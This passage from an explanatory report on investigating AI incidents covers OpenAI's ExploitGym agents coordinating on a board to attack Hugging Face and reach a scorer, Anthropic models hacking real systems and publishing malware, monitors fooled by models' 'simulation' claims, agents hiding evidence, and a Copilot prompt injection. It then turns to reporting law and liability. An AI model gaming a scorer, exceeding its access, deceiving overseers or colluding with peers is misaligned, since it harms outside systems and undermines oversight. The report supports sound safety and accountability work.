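Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, far more than three people could read in six days. The investigators therefore had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis, using about $400,000 in free computing credit from OpenAI. The agents produced well over a thousand pages.

The analysts also made mistakes that took the investigators some time to catch. One left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. When the investigators searched for agents that had considered alerting a person, the analysts returned ten cases, of which only three to six were real. The analysts also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. One summarised an agent's attempt to submit malicious code under an innocent description but did not make clear that this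 was deceptive.

GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, so Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that it deliberately misled them, though they noticed no case of this. The NTSB accepts a similar conflict of interest when it relies on an airline's experts, but it can compare their views with those of the manufacturer and the unions. Repeating part of the analysis with another developer's model would have given the investigators a similar check.

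The investigators believe that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that nobody could have covered so much evidence so quickly without AI. Their counts of messages are more reliable than their findings about motives, because a simple program can repeat a count. To study motives, they had an AI analyst classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 had mentioned learning about the scorer or gaining access to it, 89 had mentioned solutions or other agents' attempts, and 21 had mentioned helping their peers. It judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60 agents, and solutions or other agents' attempts to be the main motive for about 30.

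OpenAI's report puts more emphasis on the search for solutions. This difference remains unresolved because the investigators had no time to check the classifications closely, and an agent might have wanted another agent's work for either purpose.

It is clearer that many agents recognised they were going beyond their task. They often wrote that the attack was out of scope, but very few held back. One refused to take part after describing the activity as malicious, and none tried to alert a person. In model forensics terms, this looks more like a knowing breach than a mistake.

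However, the agents wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had reached an answer, as ExploitGym's published description suggested it would. OpenAI's version did not check this, so agents that already had the right answer could have submitted it and passed.

### Five proposed causes

In its technical report and in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI attributes the attack to several causes acting together. The type of evidence differs from cause to cause.

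| Proposed cause | Main evidence | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that no model had solved | They dominated discussion on the message board | Correlation |
| Persistence | Agents that did more reasoning used the board more | Correlation, though OpenAI set the limits on reasoning |
| Messages from other agents | Agents' reasoning after they read the messages | Individual cases |
| Conduct that training rewarded | Rewarded examples, and trends during a training run | Individual cases and correlation |
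| Weaker instructions and controls than in released products | A new test with the product's instructions and software | Preliminary experiment |

No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22 percent, but these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one of the other 700:

(0.93/198) / (0.07/700) = 47

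The agents' reasoning supports a causal link, since many concluded that their task was impossible and then looked for ways to cheat. But agents also work longer on hard tasks, which gives them more time to come across the board. OpenAI could separate these effects by giving agents equal time on solvable and unsolvable tasks, or by letting them report that a task is impossible.

ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its tasks cannot be solved in the intended way. If they are right, models had already produced correct answers to at least 70 of these tasks in some other way. Earlier test results may therefore have contained signs of cheating that nobody investigated.

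The evidence on persistence comes closer to an experiment, because OpenAI chose how much reasoning to allow each agent. If the mix of tasks was similar at each allowance, larger allowances probably did increase use of the board. It would still be unclear whether the extra reasoning made agents more willing to break the rules or only gave them more chances to do so.

OpenAI reports examples of agents influencing one another. One agent wrote that it should not harm outside systems, and paused. Another then set a six-minute deadline and told it to go ahead. Messages could also restrain agents, as when one asked the group for permission to email a dataset's owner and complied when another refused. Over 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack joined in, but agents that had gone looking for ways to cheat might have caused trouble without any encouragement. Re-running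 their decisions without the messages would help to show whether the encouragement made a difference.

During training, an agent that had to recreate a piece of software gained access to the original, copied it and earned a high reward. In one training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly probed systems they had no permission to use. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly flat, but its more serious forms, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

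Rewards for such conduct are a plausible explanation, though OpenAI writes only that they "may have contributed". The model also became more capable during training, which alone might have led it to find more openings. OpenAI had used what it learned from the attack to improve its monitors, which made them better at finding the behaviour it already suspected. Repeating the training without the rewarded cases would be a stronger test.

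After the attack, OpenAI measured how often models in ExploitGym compromised systems outside their task. In preliminary tests with the instructions and software of its coding product, Codex, the rate could fall to less than 1 percent of the rate with a simpler prompt. The simpler prompt is therefore a likely but-for cause, although OpenAI changed the instructions and the software together. The tests do not explain where the models' tendency to compromise outside systems came from.

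### Warnings before the attack

OpenAI staff saw signs of trouble at least three times before the attack. In late May, one team noticed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, an alert led responders to ExploitGym agents using an internal server as a message board, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July, heavy traffic from agents took the same server down, and responders then found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it.

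They repaired the server, and testing resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the response did not know about the message board or understand the significance of the agents' communication. By 8 July, agents had set up a new board. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the following day as a customer concerned about its own data. OpenAI did not connect the intrusion with its own agents until 20 July.

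Wijk and colleagues could not examine why staff had missed the connection, because their seven questions did not cover OpenAI's response. The NTSB, which had no such restriction, asked why the FAA had not moved Route 4 after a near miss.

OpenAI says that the system it now uses to monitor agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But staff also received the June alert, and they let the test continue. The new monitor may therefore matter less than a rule change that requires staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

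### The models or the security?

Commentators disagree about whether the main fault lay in the models or in OpenAI's security. In *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos, McKerchar sees the attack mainly as a failure of containment and argues that long-established security practices still determine how such cases turn out. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complains that few people seem ready to face what the attack implies about AI.

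Both causes pass the but-for test. With sound isolation, the agents could not have reached Hugging Face, and if they had stopped when their tasks proved impossible, the weak isolation would have done no harm. Security is the better place to start, because a company can repair it sooner and it protects against faults nobody has found yet. But security alone is not enough, since agents need access to real systems for much of their useful work.

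On 4 August, UK AISI reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a separate test. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so a leak in the test environment cannot explain what the model did.

### Anthropic revises its first account

Anthropic has investigated four other incidents, in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during hacking exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but an outside partner had built the exercises with a wrong setting that left them connected. Anthropic disclosed three of the incidents on 30 July and described them as closer to operational failures. The models had often written that they were in a simulation, and Anthropic took this to be what they believed.

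In September, Anthropic withdrew that conclusion and conceded that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote. The NTSB had avoided this error with the Uber operator by checking her account against video and phone records. Anthropic now blames biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify what it is doing, and recklessness in pursuing a task.

In the most worrying incident, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public code library, and fifteen outside systems installed the software. Unlike the investigators at OpenAI, Anthropic's researchers could still run the model, so they restarted it from points in the original transcript and changed its input.

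| What the researchers did | What the model did |
|---|---|
| Showed it each piece of evidence separately | Judged 79 percent of it to come from real systems, compared with about 1 percent during the incident |
| Added signs that the internet was real, just before it committed to its plan | Acknowledged that it might be real in 88 percent of re-runs instead of 11, but went outside its limits about as often (45 percent) |
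| Told it outright that it was connected to the real internet | Never continued by the original route, though in 22 percent of re-runs it looked for a simulated alternative |
| Reminded it which systems it was allowed to touch | Stopped at once in 90 percent of re-runs, but in only 40 percent if the reminder came three turns earlier |

The first comparison probably overstates the bias, because the researchers asked the model directly whether each piece of evidence was real, but for the incident they counted only what it wrote unprompted. The re-runs are better evidence. Weakening the model's belief in the simulation did not reduce the harmful actions, as it should have if a sincere belief had been the main cause. The belief still had some effect, because the model gave up its original route when the evidence was conclusive.

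Of the other two models that Anthropic studied closely, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. The other, an internal research model, stopped as soon as it concluded that the internet was real, but it carried on in most re-runs, so the original outcome may have been lucky. Anthropic's first explanation, that the models thought they were in a simulation, had hidden these differences.

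These experiments have limits. Each re-run began partway through an incident, so the model may have been partly continuing the harmful conduct already in its transcript. Anthropic also used AI graders to classify the results and could not check all of them by hand.

Anthropic's AI tools had missed incidents before. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a group of transcripts that included the fourth incident, which staff found in August while gathering material for METR. Staff then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other case as serious. When Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads models' reasoning, it missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation. In the Hugging Face inquiry, the outside investigators' AI analysts had likewise adopted the viewpoint of the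 agents they were studying.

Anthropic also looked for the source of the biased reasoning in its training and found no single root cause. Examples appeared in training runs but did not become more common as training went on, whereas the conduct that OpenAI measured did. Adding exercises designed to teach better behaviour reduced biased reasoning in a separate test. Like OpenAI's test of its product instructions, this result supports a remedy but does not show where the problem began.

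METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents, initially for eight weeks. It will have access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and can question staff, who may share confidential information. It has since published other work on Anthropic. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's own document, and *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Searches in early December 2026 found no METR report on the incidents.

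## Who must keep records, report, investigate and pay?

Several laws require companies to report serious failures of machine learning systems, but most require only notice of the failure. As of December 2026, the company involved still largely decides which records are kept, whether outsiders may investigate and how much they may publish. A court can make the company pay even if no one has found the cause.

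### A flight recorder for machines

*The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), by the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka, proposes that robots and other autonomous systems should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. "Black box" here means the recorder, not a system whose workings are hidden. The recorder would continuously store time-stamped data on what the robot sensed, what it decided to do and the commands it sent to its motors.

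Uber's car in the Tempe crash already kept similar logs, but the NTSB had to get them from the company it was investigating. A recorder built to a common standard, which investigators could read without Uber's help, would have settled any doubt about the sequence of labels but would not have shown why the software assigned them.

For an AI agent, the transcript provides much of this record. Ezell and colleagues decided what else to keep by starting from the possible causes of a failure. The table applies their three groups of causes to the bank's agent. Scaffolding is the code that connects a model to its tools and passes information between them.

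| Group of causes | What it covers | Example at the bank | Records that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and feedback, learning methods, standing instructions, scaffolding | A new release tells the agent to work faster | Standing instructions, change logs, scaffolding logs |
| Contextual factors | The task, the tools, the available information | The tool that opens attachments times out | The user's request, tool errors, the files themselves |
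| Cognitive errors | Faults in observing, understanding, deciding or acting | The agent reads the tax return but mistakes freelance income for a debt | Reasoning text, answers and actions |

Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" to describe faults visible in the agent's behaviour, without assuming that the agent thinks as a person does. They also say that every incident report should name the exact model version and the tools, and include logs with the sensitive parts removed. The company should keep the complete logs of every component, the training documentation, and the state of each tool before, during and after the run, in case an investigator asks for them.

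In 2025, Microsoft repaired a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal confidential data, without the user doing anything. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from the public notices whether Copilot had failed to identify the instructions as an attacker's, or had identified them and followed them anyway. To find out, they would have needed its reasoning text and activity logs.

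Even a perfect transcript of an agent's actions doesn't show how the organisation made its decisions. For example, it could not explain why OpenAI's staff let the ExploitGym test continue after an alert in June. Sidhu and colleagues want companies to keep records of who approved a change, which safeguards they relied on and how staff were supposed to pass on a warning.

### What a re-run needs

Suppose our applicant complains three months after the agent refused her loan, and the bank wants to run the case again. It needs:

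- the full transcript, including the standing instructions and everything the tools returned;
- a copy of the files as they stood before the run;
- the exact model version, with the settings that control random choice;
- the same version of the scaffolding;
- a stand-in for each outside service, such as the credit bureau, that gives the answers it gave that day.

If the bureau has since updated her file, the agent will be deciding a different case. If the supplier has retired the model, the bank can test only its successor, which may not have the fault.

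The cost of storage is a weak excuse for not keeping these records. Suppose each of the bank's 100,000 applications a year produces half a megabyte of transcript and five megabytes of attachments. A year's records would take up 550 gigabytes and cost about $11 a month to store, at 2 cents a gigabyte. Keeping an old model usable costs more, because the supplier has to maintain chips and compatible software to run it. A supplier could reasonably do this for a fixed period after retiring a model, and for longer if somebody reports a serious incident.

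Privacy is a better objection. The bank's complete record includes the applicant's tax return, and other people's files may include medical letters or details of a divorce. Replacing names with codes does not fully solve the problem, and Sidhu and colleagues cite research on attacks that re-identify people in such data. Companies also promise customers that they will delete data. According to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default in 2025, or for up to two years if it detected a breach of its rules. Anthropic and OpenAI both offered some customers agreements to store nothing.

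If the supplier deleted its log after 30 days, the log would be gone before our applicant complained. The EU's AI Act requires the logs of "high-risk" systems, including those used for credit scoring, to be kept for at least six months. Ezell and colleagues suggest that companies keep logs for a short period by default, extend it once an investigation begins, and set a longer period for agents that handle money or use people's accounts. For loans, it would make sense to keep the record for as long as the applicant can contest the decision, and to let staff open it only for that purpose.

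The bank could not reasonably log every page its loan officer read and every remark he made, because that would be intrusive surveillance of an employee. Logging an AI agent in such detail mainly affects the customer's privacy.

Records also need protection from the agents whose conduct they document. In October 2026, METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. METR wants companies to treat the tools that record agents' conduct as critical to security, according to its *Updates*. In two three-week projects in 2026, METR found new weaknesses in the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own agents.

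### Reports to the authorities

Sidhu and colleagues compare the main reporting laws for AI. The table lists these laws alongside a standing order from NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, on crashes involving self-driving and driver-assistance systems.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Start date | Must the report explain the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental rights law | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, otherwise 15 | August 2026 in the original Act | No, but the provider must then investigate |
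| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" with one of the most advanced models | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | January 2026 | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same as in California | 72 hours | January 2027 | No |
| NHTSA's standing order | A crash with the system in use shortly before or during it | 5 days for serious crashes, monthly for lesser ones | 2021, with the 5-day limit since June 2025 | No |

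The New York law is therefore not yet in force in December 2026. Article 73 applies to high-risk systems, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for these, until December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. Under that postponement, the bank would not yet have to report to anyone about its credit model. Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures without undue delay.

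California requires a developer to report only the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short plain-language description, and whether the model was in use inside the company. These reports are not public, but the state will publish an anonymised annual summary from 2027. NHTSA collects more detail, including whether the automated system was on, and publishes much of it. But a company can fully complete NHTSA's crash form without explaining why its software failed to brake.

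Article 73 comes closest to the practice of accident investigators. A provider must report harm once it has established that its system caused it or was reasonably likely to have done so, and may send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem. Until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, much as wreckage is left in place for crash investigators. The most explicit demand for a cause, however, is in a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. Ezell and colleagues quote a 2025 draft in which signatories promise to give the authorities "a root cause analysis" and the chain of events as far as they can reconstruct it.

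The triggers are narrow too. SB 53 covers deaths and injuries from stolen model weights or loss of control, and harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face attack caused no such harm. The clause most likely to cover it is the one on models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, since some agents falsified their records. But that clause also requires evidence of a materially higher catastrophic risk, and the agents' reasoning suggested that they were trying to fool an automated scorer. So one of the most serious known incidents involving AI agents may have fallen outside the law, even though the law covers the agents' developer.

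The 15 days also don't begin until the company knows there is something to report, so they never begin if nobody outside the company notices a failure and automated monitors miss it. After Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, OpenAI took four days to connect it with its own agents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people reported 38.3 percent of incidents and automated monitors found the rest.

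### What METR asked for

On 28 July 2026, METR published a proposal for investigating AI agents that act against their users' intentions. Its report that May had documented 44 such cases, using non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log these incidents systematically and investigate the worst in depth. Independent researchers would lead the investigations, or at least review them thoroughly.

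Investigators would first establish the scope and nature of the conduct. METR's questions include which models took part, what safeguards were active, how the agent's reasoning developed, whether it tried to deceive people, and whether it would have done something worse in slightly different circumstances. Investigators would then look for root causes, asking whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned remedy would reliably address the causes.

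METR asks for the access investigators would need to answer these questions. They need to run the models involved, because nobody can otherwise establish what an agent would have done in other circumstances. They also need interviews with staff, and either complete transcripts or the environments in which the agents worked. To study training, they would use a language model to find and count similar incidents in the training data. In the most thorough inquiries, they would retrain models without parts of the data. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, and suggests that investigators conducting narrower inquiries publish the basic facts sooner.

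The proposal is much closer to a root cause inquiry than anything in the reporting laws, but it relies on companies agreeing to it. The Hugging Face inquiry, which followed within weeks, could not run the main model or examine its training. Wijk and colleagues also focused mostly on 7 to 13 July, after the agents had taken over an internal server on 4 July. That earlier takeover might have shown whether the attack was part of a longer pattern.

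### Who controls what gets published

The terms of METR's work with Anthropic changed during the autumn of 2026. Jurkovic and colleagues wrote their October review under an agreement that let Anthropic veto publication or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and its comments led only to minor changes. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's.

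The next assessment, published on 5 November, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic could now redact only non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether the findings depended on it. METR reports that it could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

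METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered. With the table, readers at least know where the gaps are. But METR also says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers cannot judge whether METR chose the right ones.

The redactions did not stop METR from disagreeing with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risks from the company's models as of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. A company that wanted only flattering reviews would probably not have agreed to terms that allowed this. But these were assessments of risk, and an inquiry into a particular failure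 could embarrass a company more.

Anthropic reasonably argues that some secrecy is justified because details of its safety work could help attackers and information about computing power and training is commercially sensitive. It also says that evaluators should hold no equity in the companies they assess. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it does not depend on fees from any one developer. But it still needs access from developers, and a company that dislikes one report can refuse to cooperate with the next.

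Outsiders who arrive after an incident may also be too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face attack arose long before a final model existed, so tests of the finished product could not have caught it. Apollo wants evaluators to work inside companies with the same access as staff. It hopes to do this work itself, but its argument applies to any evaluator. Evaluators who already know the systems would also lose less time after a failure.

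The US government has so far relied on promises. In September 2026, developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic says the signatories pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Hiring an auditor does not by itself oblige a company to investigate when an agent breaks into someone else's systems.

### A public accident board

A public board could choose its own questions. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed one in 2016, in *The dangers of faulty, biased, or malicious algorithms requires independent oversight*. His National Algorithms Safety Board would investigate serious failures much as the NTSB investigates crashes, review plans for important systems in advance, and monitor them in use. More recent arguments focus on what happens inside AI companies. The newsletter article *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* notes that developers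 use their most capable models internally first, often months before the public can, and that no federal framework requires independent assessment of the risks. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), METR's president told a subcommittee that policymakers need reliable facts about what AI systems have been observed to do.

AI is not a single industry like aviation, so a board would have to investigate failures in hospitals, banks and cars, where existing regulators understand the setting better. That is a good reason to leave most cases to those regulators. It does not apply to a fault in a general-purpose model that appears in all three places at once, or to incidents during a developer's own tests, which no sector regulator monitors.

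Another difficulty is that a developer may replace the model several times during an inquiry as long as the NTSB's. A finding about the original model's weights would then be of little use, but one about a reward, a testing practice or the handling of alerts could still apply to its successors. A board could also issue urgent recommendations early, as the NTSB did over Route 4.

Finding experts may be the hardest problem. Few people outside the leading developers can analyse training runs on this scale, and the government would have to compete with the developers' salaries to hire them. An AI board could borrow staff from rival developers, as the NTSB does from airlines and manufacturers, but a company would object to showing its training methods to a competitor's staff.

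The United States tried something similar for computer security with the Cyber Safety Review Board, which began work in 2022. The board brought together officials and industry experts but could not compel anyone to give evidence. Its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) examined how hackers had used a stolen digital key to read government email. Microsoft had publicly offered a likely explanation of how the hackers got the key. The board found that Microsoft did not know, and criticised it for taking months to correct its statement. An outside investigation can therefore be useful even when cooperation is voluntary. But the government dismissed the board's members in January 2025, while they were investigating another major intrusion, so a board without a firm basis in law may not last.

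A small board for the most severe incidents seems worth having, provided that it can order companies to preserve models and records. If it needed a company's invitation to investigate, it could not investigate companies that refused. The board would be less useful as a general investigator of AI failures.

### A claim over a robot mower

A victim who sues for compensation needs evidence that belongs to the company she is suing. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply to products marketed after 9 December 2026, tries to deal with this problem. It counts software as a product, whether it comes inside a device or on its own. A claimant has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect.

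Suppose a woman buys a new robot mower in spring 2027. A neural network in its camera system is supposed to recognise people and stop the blades. One evening the mower runs over her foot while she is wearing sandals.

She must first present enough evidence to make her claim plausible, such as medical records, photographs and the mower's position when it stopped. The court can then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, which might include the camera log, the software version and safety test results. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court must presume that the mower was defective. It must also presume a defect if she shows that the mower broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury, or that it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.

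Suppose the manufacturer hands over everything, and the log shows that the network gave "person" a low score, but nobody can say why. The court can still presume a defect, or that the defect caused her injury, if she shows that this is at least likely and if proving it would be excessively difficult for her, particularly because of technical complexity. She does not have to explain how the network works, or how its workings make the proof difficult.

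A re-run could supply the evidence that a defect is likely. Her expert buys the same mower with the same software and sends it towards a dummy foot in a sandal 40 times at dusk. It fails to stop six times, while a rival's mower stops every time in 40 trials. If the two mowers were equally safe, the chance that all six failures would fall on hers is about 1.3 percent:

(40 × 39 × 38 × 37 × 36 × 35) / (80 × 79 × 78 × 77 × 76 × 75) = 0.013

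The court might well find a defect likely on that evidence. The manufacturer can rebut the presumption, perhaps by showing that grass had covered the lens and that the mower had warned her to clean it. In most countries, the manufacturer can also try to show that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That would be difficult here, since an expert found the defect using a dummy foot.

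The presumptions do not require anyone to find the root cause. The woman could win without learning whether the training images contained too few sandals, and the manufacturer could pay her and leave the network unrepaired. The law on harm caused by employees is similar. If a gardener had injured her through carelessness, she could usually have sued his employer without proving what he was thinking.

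The directive would not help our loan applicant, because it covers death, injury (including recognised psychological harm), property damage and data loss, but not purely financial loss or discrimination. The Commission proposed a second directive that would have made some other claims involving AI easier to prove, but abandoned it in 2025. The applicant would have to rely on national credit and equality law, under which she may still have to show why she was refused, even if the lender has not explained its decision.

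### The nearest human

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes another way responsibility can be misplaced. She compares some operators to the part of a car that is designed to collapse in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone protects the technology and the company behind it, because the blame falls on the nearest person, who may have had little control over what the machine did. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and the pilots suddenly had to take over in confusing conditions. Much of the public discussion treated the crash as simple pilot error.

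The aftermath of the Tempe crash partly fits this pattern. In 2019, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. They charged the operator with negligent homicide the following year, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Uber did pay a settlement to relatives of the dead woman, agreed within two weeks of the crash. But nobody at the company who had removed the second operator or left the videos unwatched was charged.

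The operator was still partly to blame, since an attentive person would have had time to respond. Elish's idea is most useful here as a warning against putting too much of the blame on her, since blaming her did nothing to change the conditions in which the next operator would work. Awad and Levine's experiments suggest that juries may make the same mistake, although the effect was small in their national sample.

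Companies can also create crumple zones by adding a human check that cannot work. If the bank's officer must approve 40 of the model's refusals in a four-hour afternoon, he has six minutes for each, including reading any tax return. His signature makes him responsible for decisions he has no time to examine. An investigator could test whether the check is real by slipping in files with obvious mistakes and counting how many the officer catches.

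The new EU directive gives victims some protection against this. If a defect and another person's carelessness together cause an injury, the manufacturer still owes the victim the full amount. If a contractor had been supervising the mower, the manufacturer could not have reduced her compensation by blaming him, though it might later have tried to recover part of the money from him.

### Insurers and the price of candour

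Insurers will often pay for these failures. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the risk from AI agents currently falls under ordinary policies that do not mention AI, so insurers have not priced it. Some insurers are now adding exclusions for AI, which leaves businesses to bear the losses. Three suppliers provide the models behind more than 80 percent of deployments, so one defect could produce claims from thousands of customers at once. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude failures of these suppliers for now, and think governments may have to help cover the worst catastrophes.

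Trout and colleagues also want insurers to encourage or require a structured forensic report before settling a major claim. This would give many companies a financial reason to investigate, which the reporting laws do not. The Closed Claims Project set a precedent in medicine by pooling data from malpractice cases and using it to improve practice. Trout and colleagues credit the project with helping to reduce deaths sharply. Trout works for a company that insures AI, so he has an interest in a larger role for insurers, but the medical example does not depend on that interest.

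A frank report can also help the people who are suing. Suppose the mower's manufacturer faces five claims of €200,000, each with a 50 percent chance of success, and an internal report naming the cause would raise that chance to 90 percent. Writing the report would add 5 × 0.4 × €200,000 = €400,000 to the company's expected payouts. If the report led to a repair that prevented ten similar injuries, the company would avoid 10 × 0.5 × €200,000 = €1 million in expected payouts and be €600,000 better off. If the repair prevented only three injuries, the company would avoid €300,000 and be €100,000 worse off, even though the report had spared three people a foot injury.

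The directive's disclosure rules give manufacturers a reason to hand over existing reports, but also a reason not to write them. A manufacturer that withholds a report risks a presumption that its product was defective, while one that never wrote a report has none to disclose. The same is true of logs, unless the law requires the company to keep them. Duties to keep records and duties to disclose them therefore work better together.

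Aviation eases the conflict by keeping the NTSB's reports out of lawsuits and by protecting pilots who report their own mistakes. Trout and colleagues propose an anonymous database for AI, modelled on aviation's and run by the US standards agency NIST, alongside compulsory disclosure of severe incidents. Anonymity would be harder in AI because only a handful of companies could have filed a report about an agent escaping from a developer's internal test, whereas a pilot who reports a missed altitude is one of many thousands. The database might work better for businesses that use agents, such as our bank, than for developers.

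Legislators could instead protect only the manufacturer's written opinion about the cause, which would go to the regulator or an accident board and stay out of court. The woman with the injured foot would still get the camera log, the software version and the test results, and could have her own expert examine them. But she would lose what might be the best explanation of her injury, and would have to pay someone to work out the cause again.
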